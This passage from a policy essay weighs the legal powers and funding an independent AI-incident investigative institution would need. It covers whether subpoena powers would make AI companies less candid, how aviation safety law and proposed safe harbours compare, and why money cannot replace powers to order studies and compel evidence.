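### Would companies become less candid?

The hardest objection to answer is that a company that expects a subpoena may write less down, stop studying its users or tell its staff to phone each other instead of sending messages. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, and it might hesitate to do so again if each report led to an investigation.

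Under American aviation law, the NTSB must withhold voluntary safety information that is unrelated to an accident investigation if publishing it would discourage people from providing more. The law also keeps the NTSB's accident reports, though not the underlying facts, out of lawsuits for damages. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours for AI companies that report early and candidly. These should protect a company only for what it reports, or it could use them to shield what it had hidden.

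A power to order studies should also help, because avoiding research protects a company only if nobody else can do that research. If the institution could order a trial of the assistant whenever the evidence was thin, the company would gain less by not looking for problems and might prefer to find them first. Nobody has tested this with AI companies, so the institution would have to check whether the power had this effect, for example by tracking how many internal studies companies start each year.

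### What money can't buy

An institution with $98.5 million and no legal powers could run the simulated conversations on any version still on sale and recruit volunteers for its own trial. It could also pay for excellent staff, although METR's difficulties suggest that finding them would take years. But it couldn't get the March version after the company had withdrawn it, or find out which users had received it first.

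A legislature would have to give the institution those powers, along with the right to open a case, question employees and publish a finding that the company wants to keep secret. The legislature would also have to leave the powers in place after the first report that embarrassed a large employer or a minister. Employees would watch what happened to the first person who used the protected reporting channel, and if she lost her job, higher salaries for investigators wouldn't reassure them.
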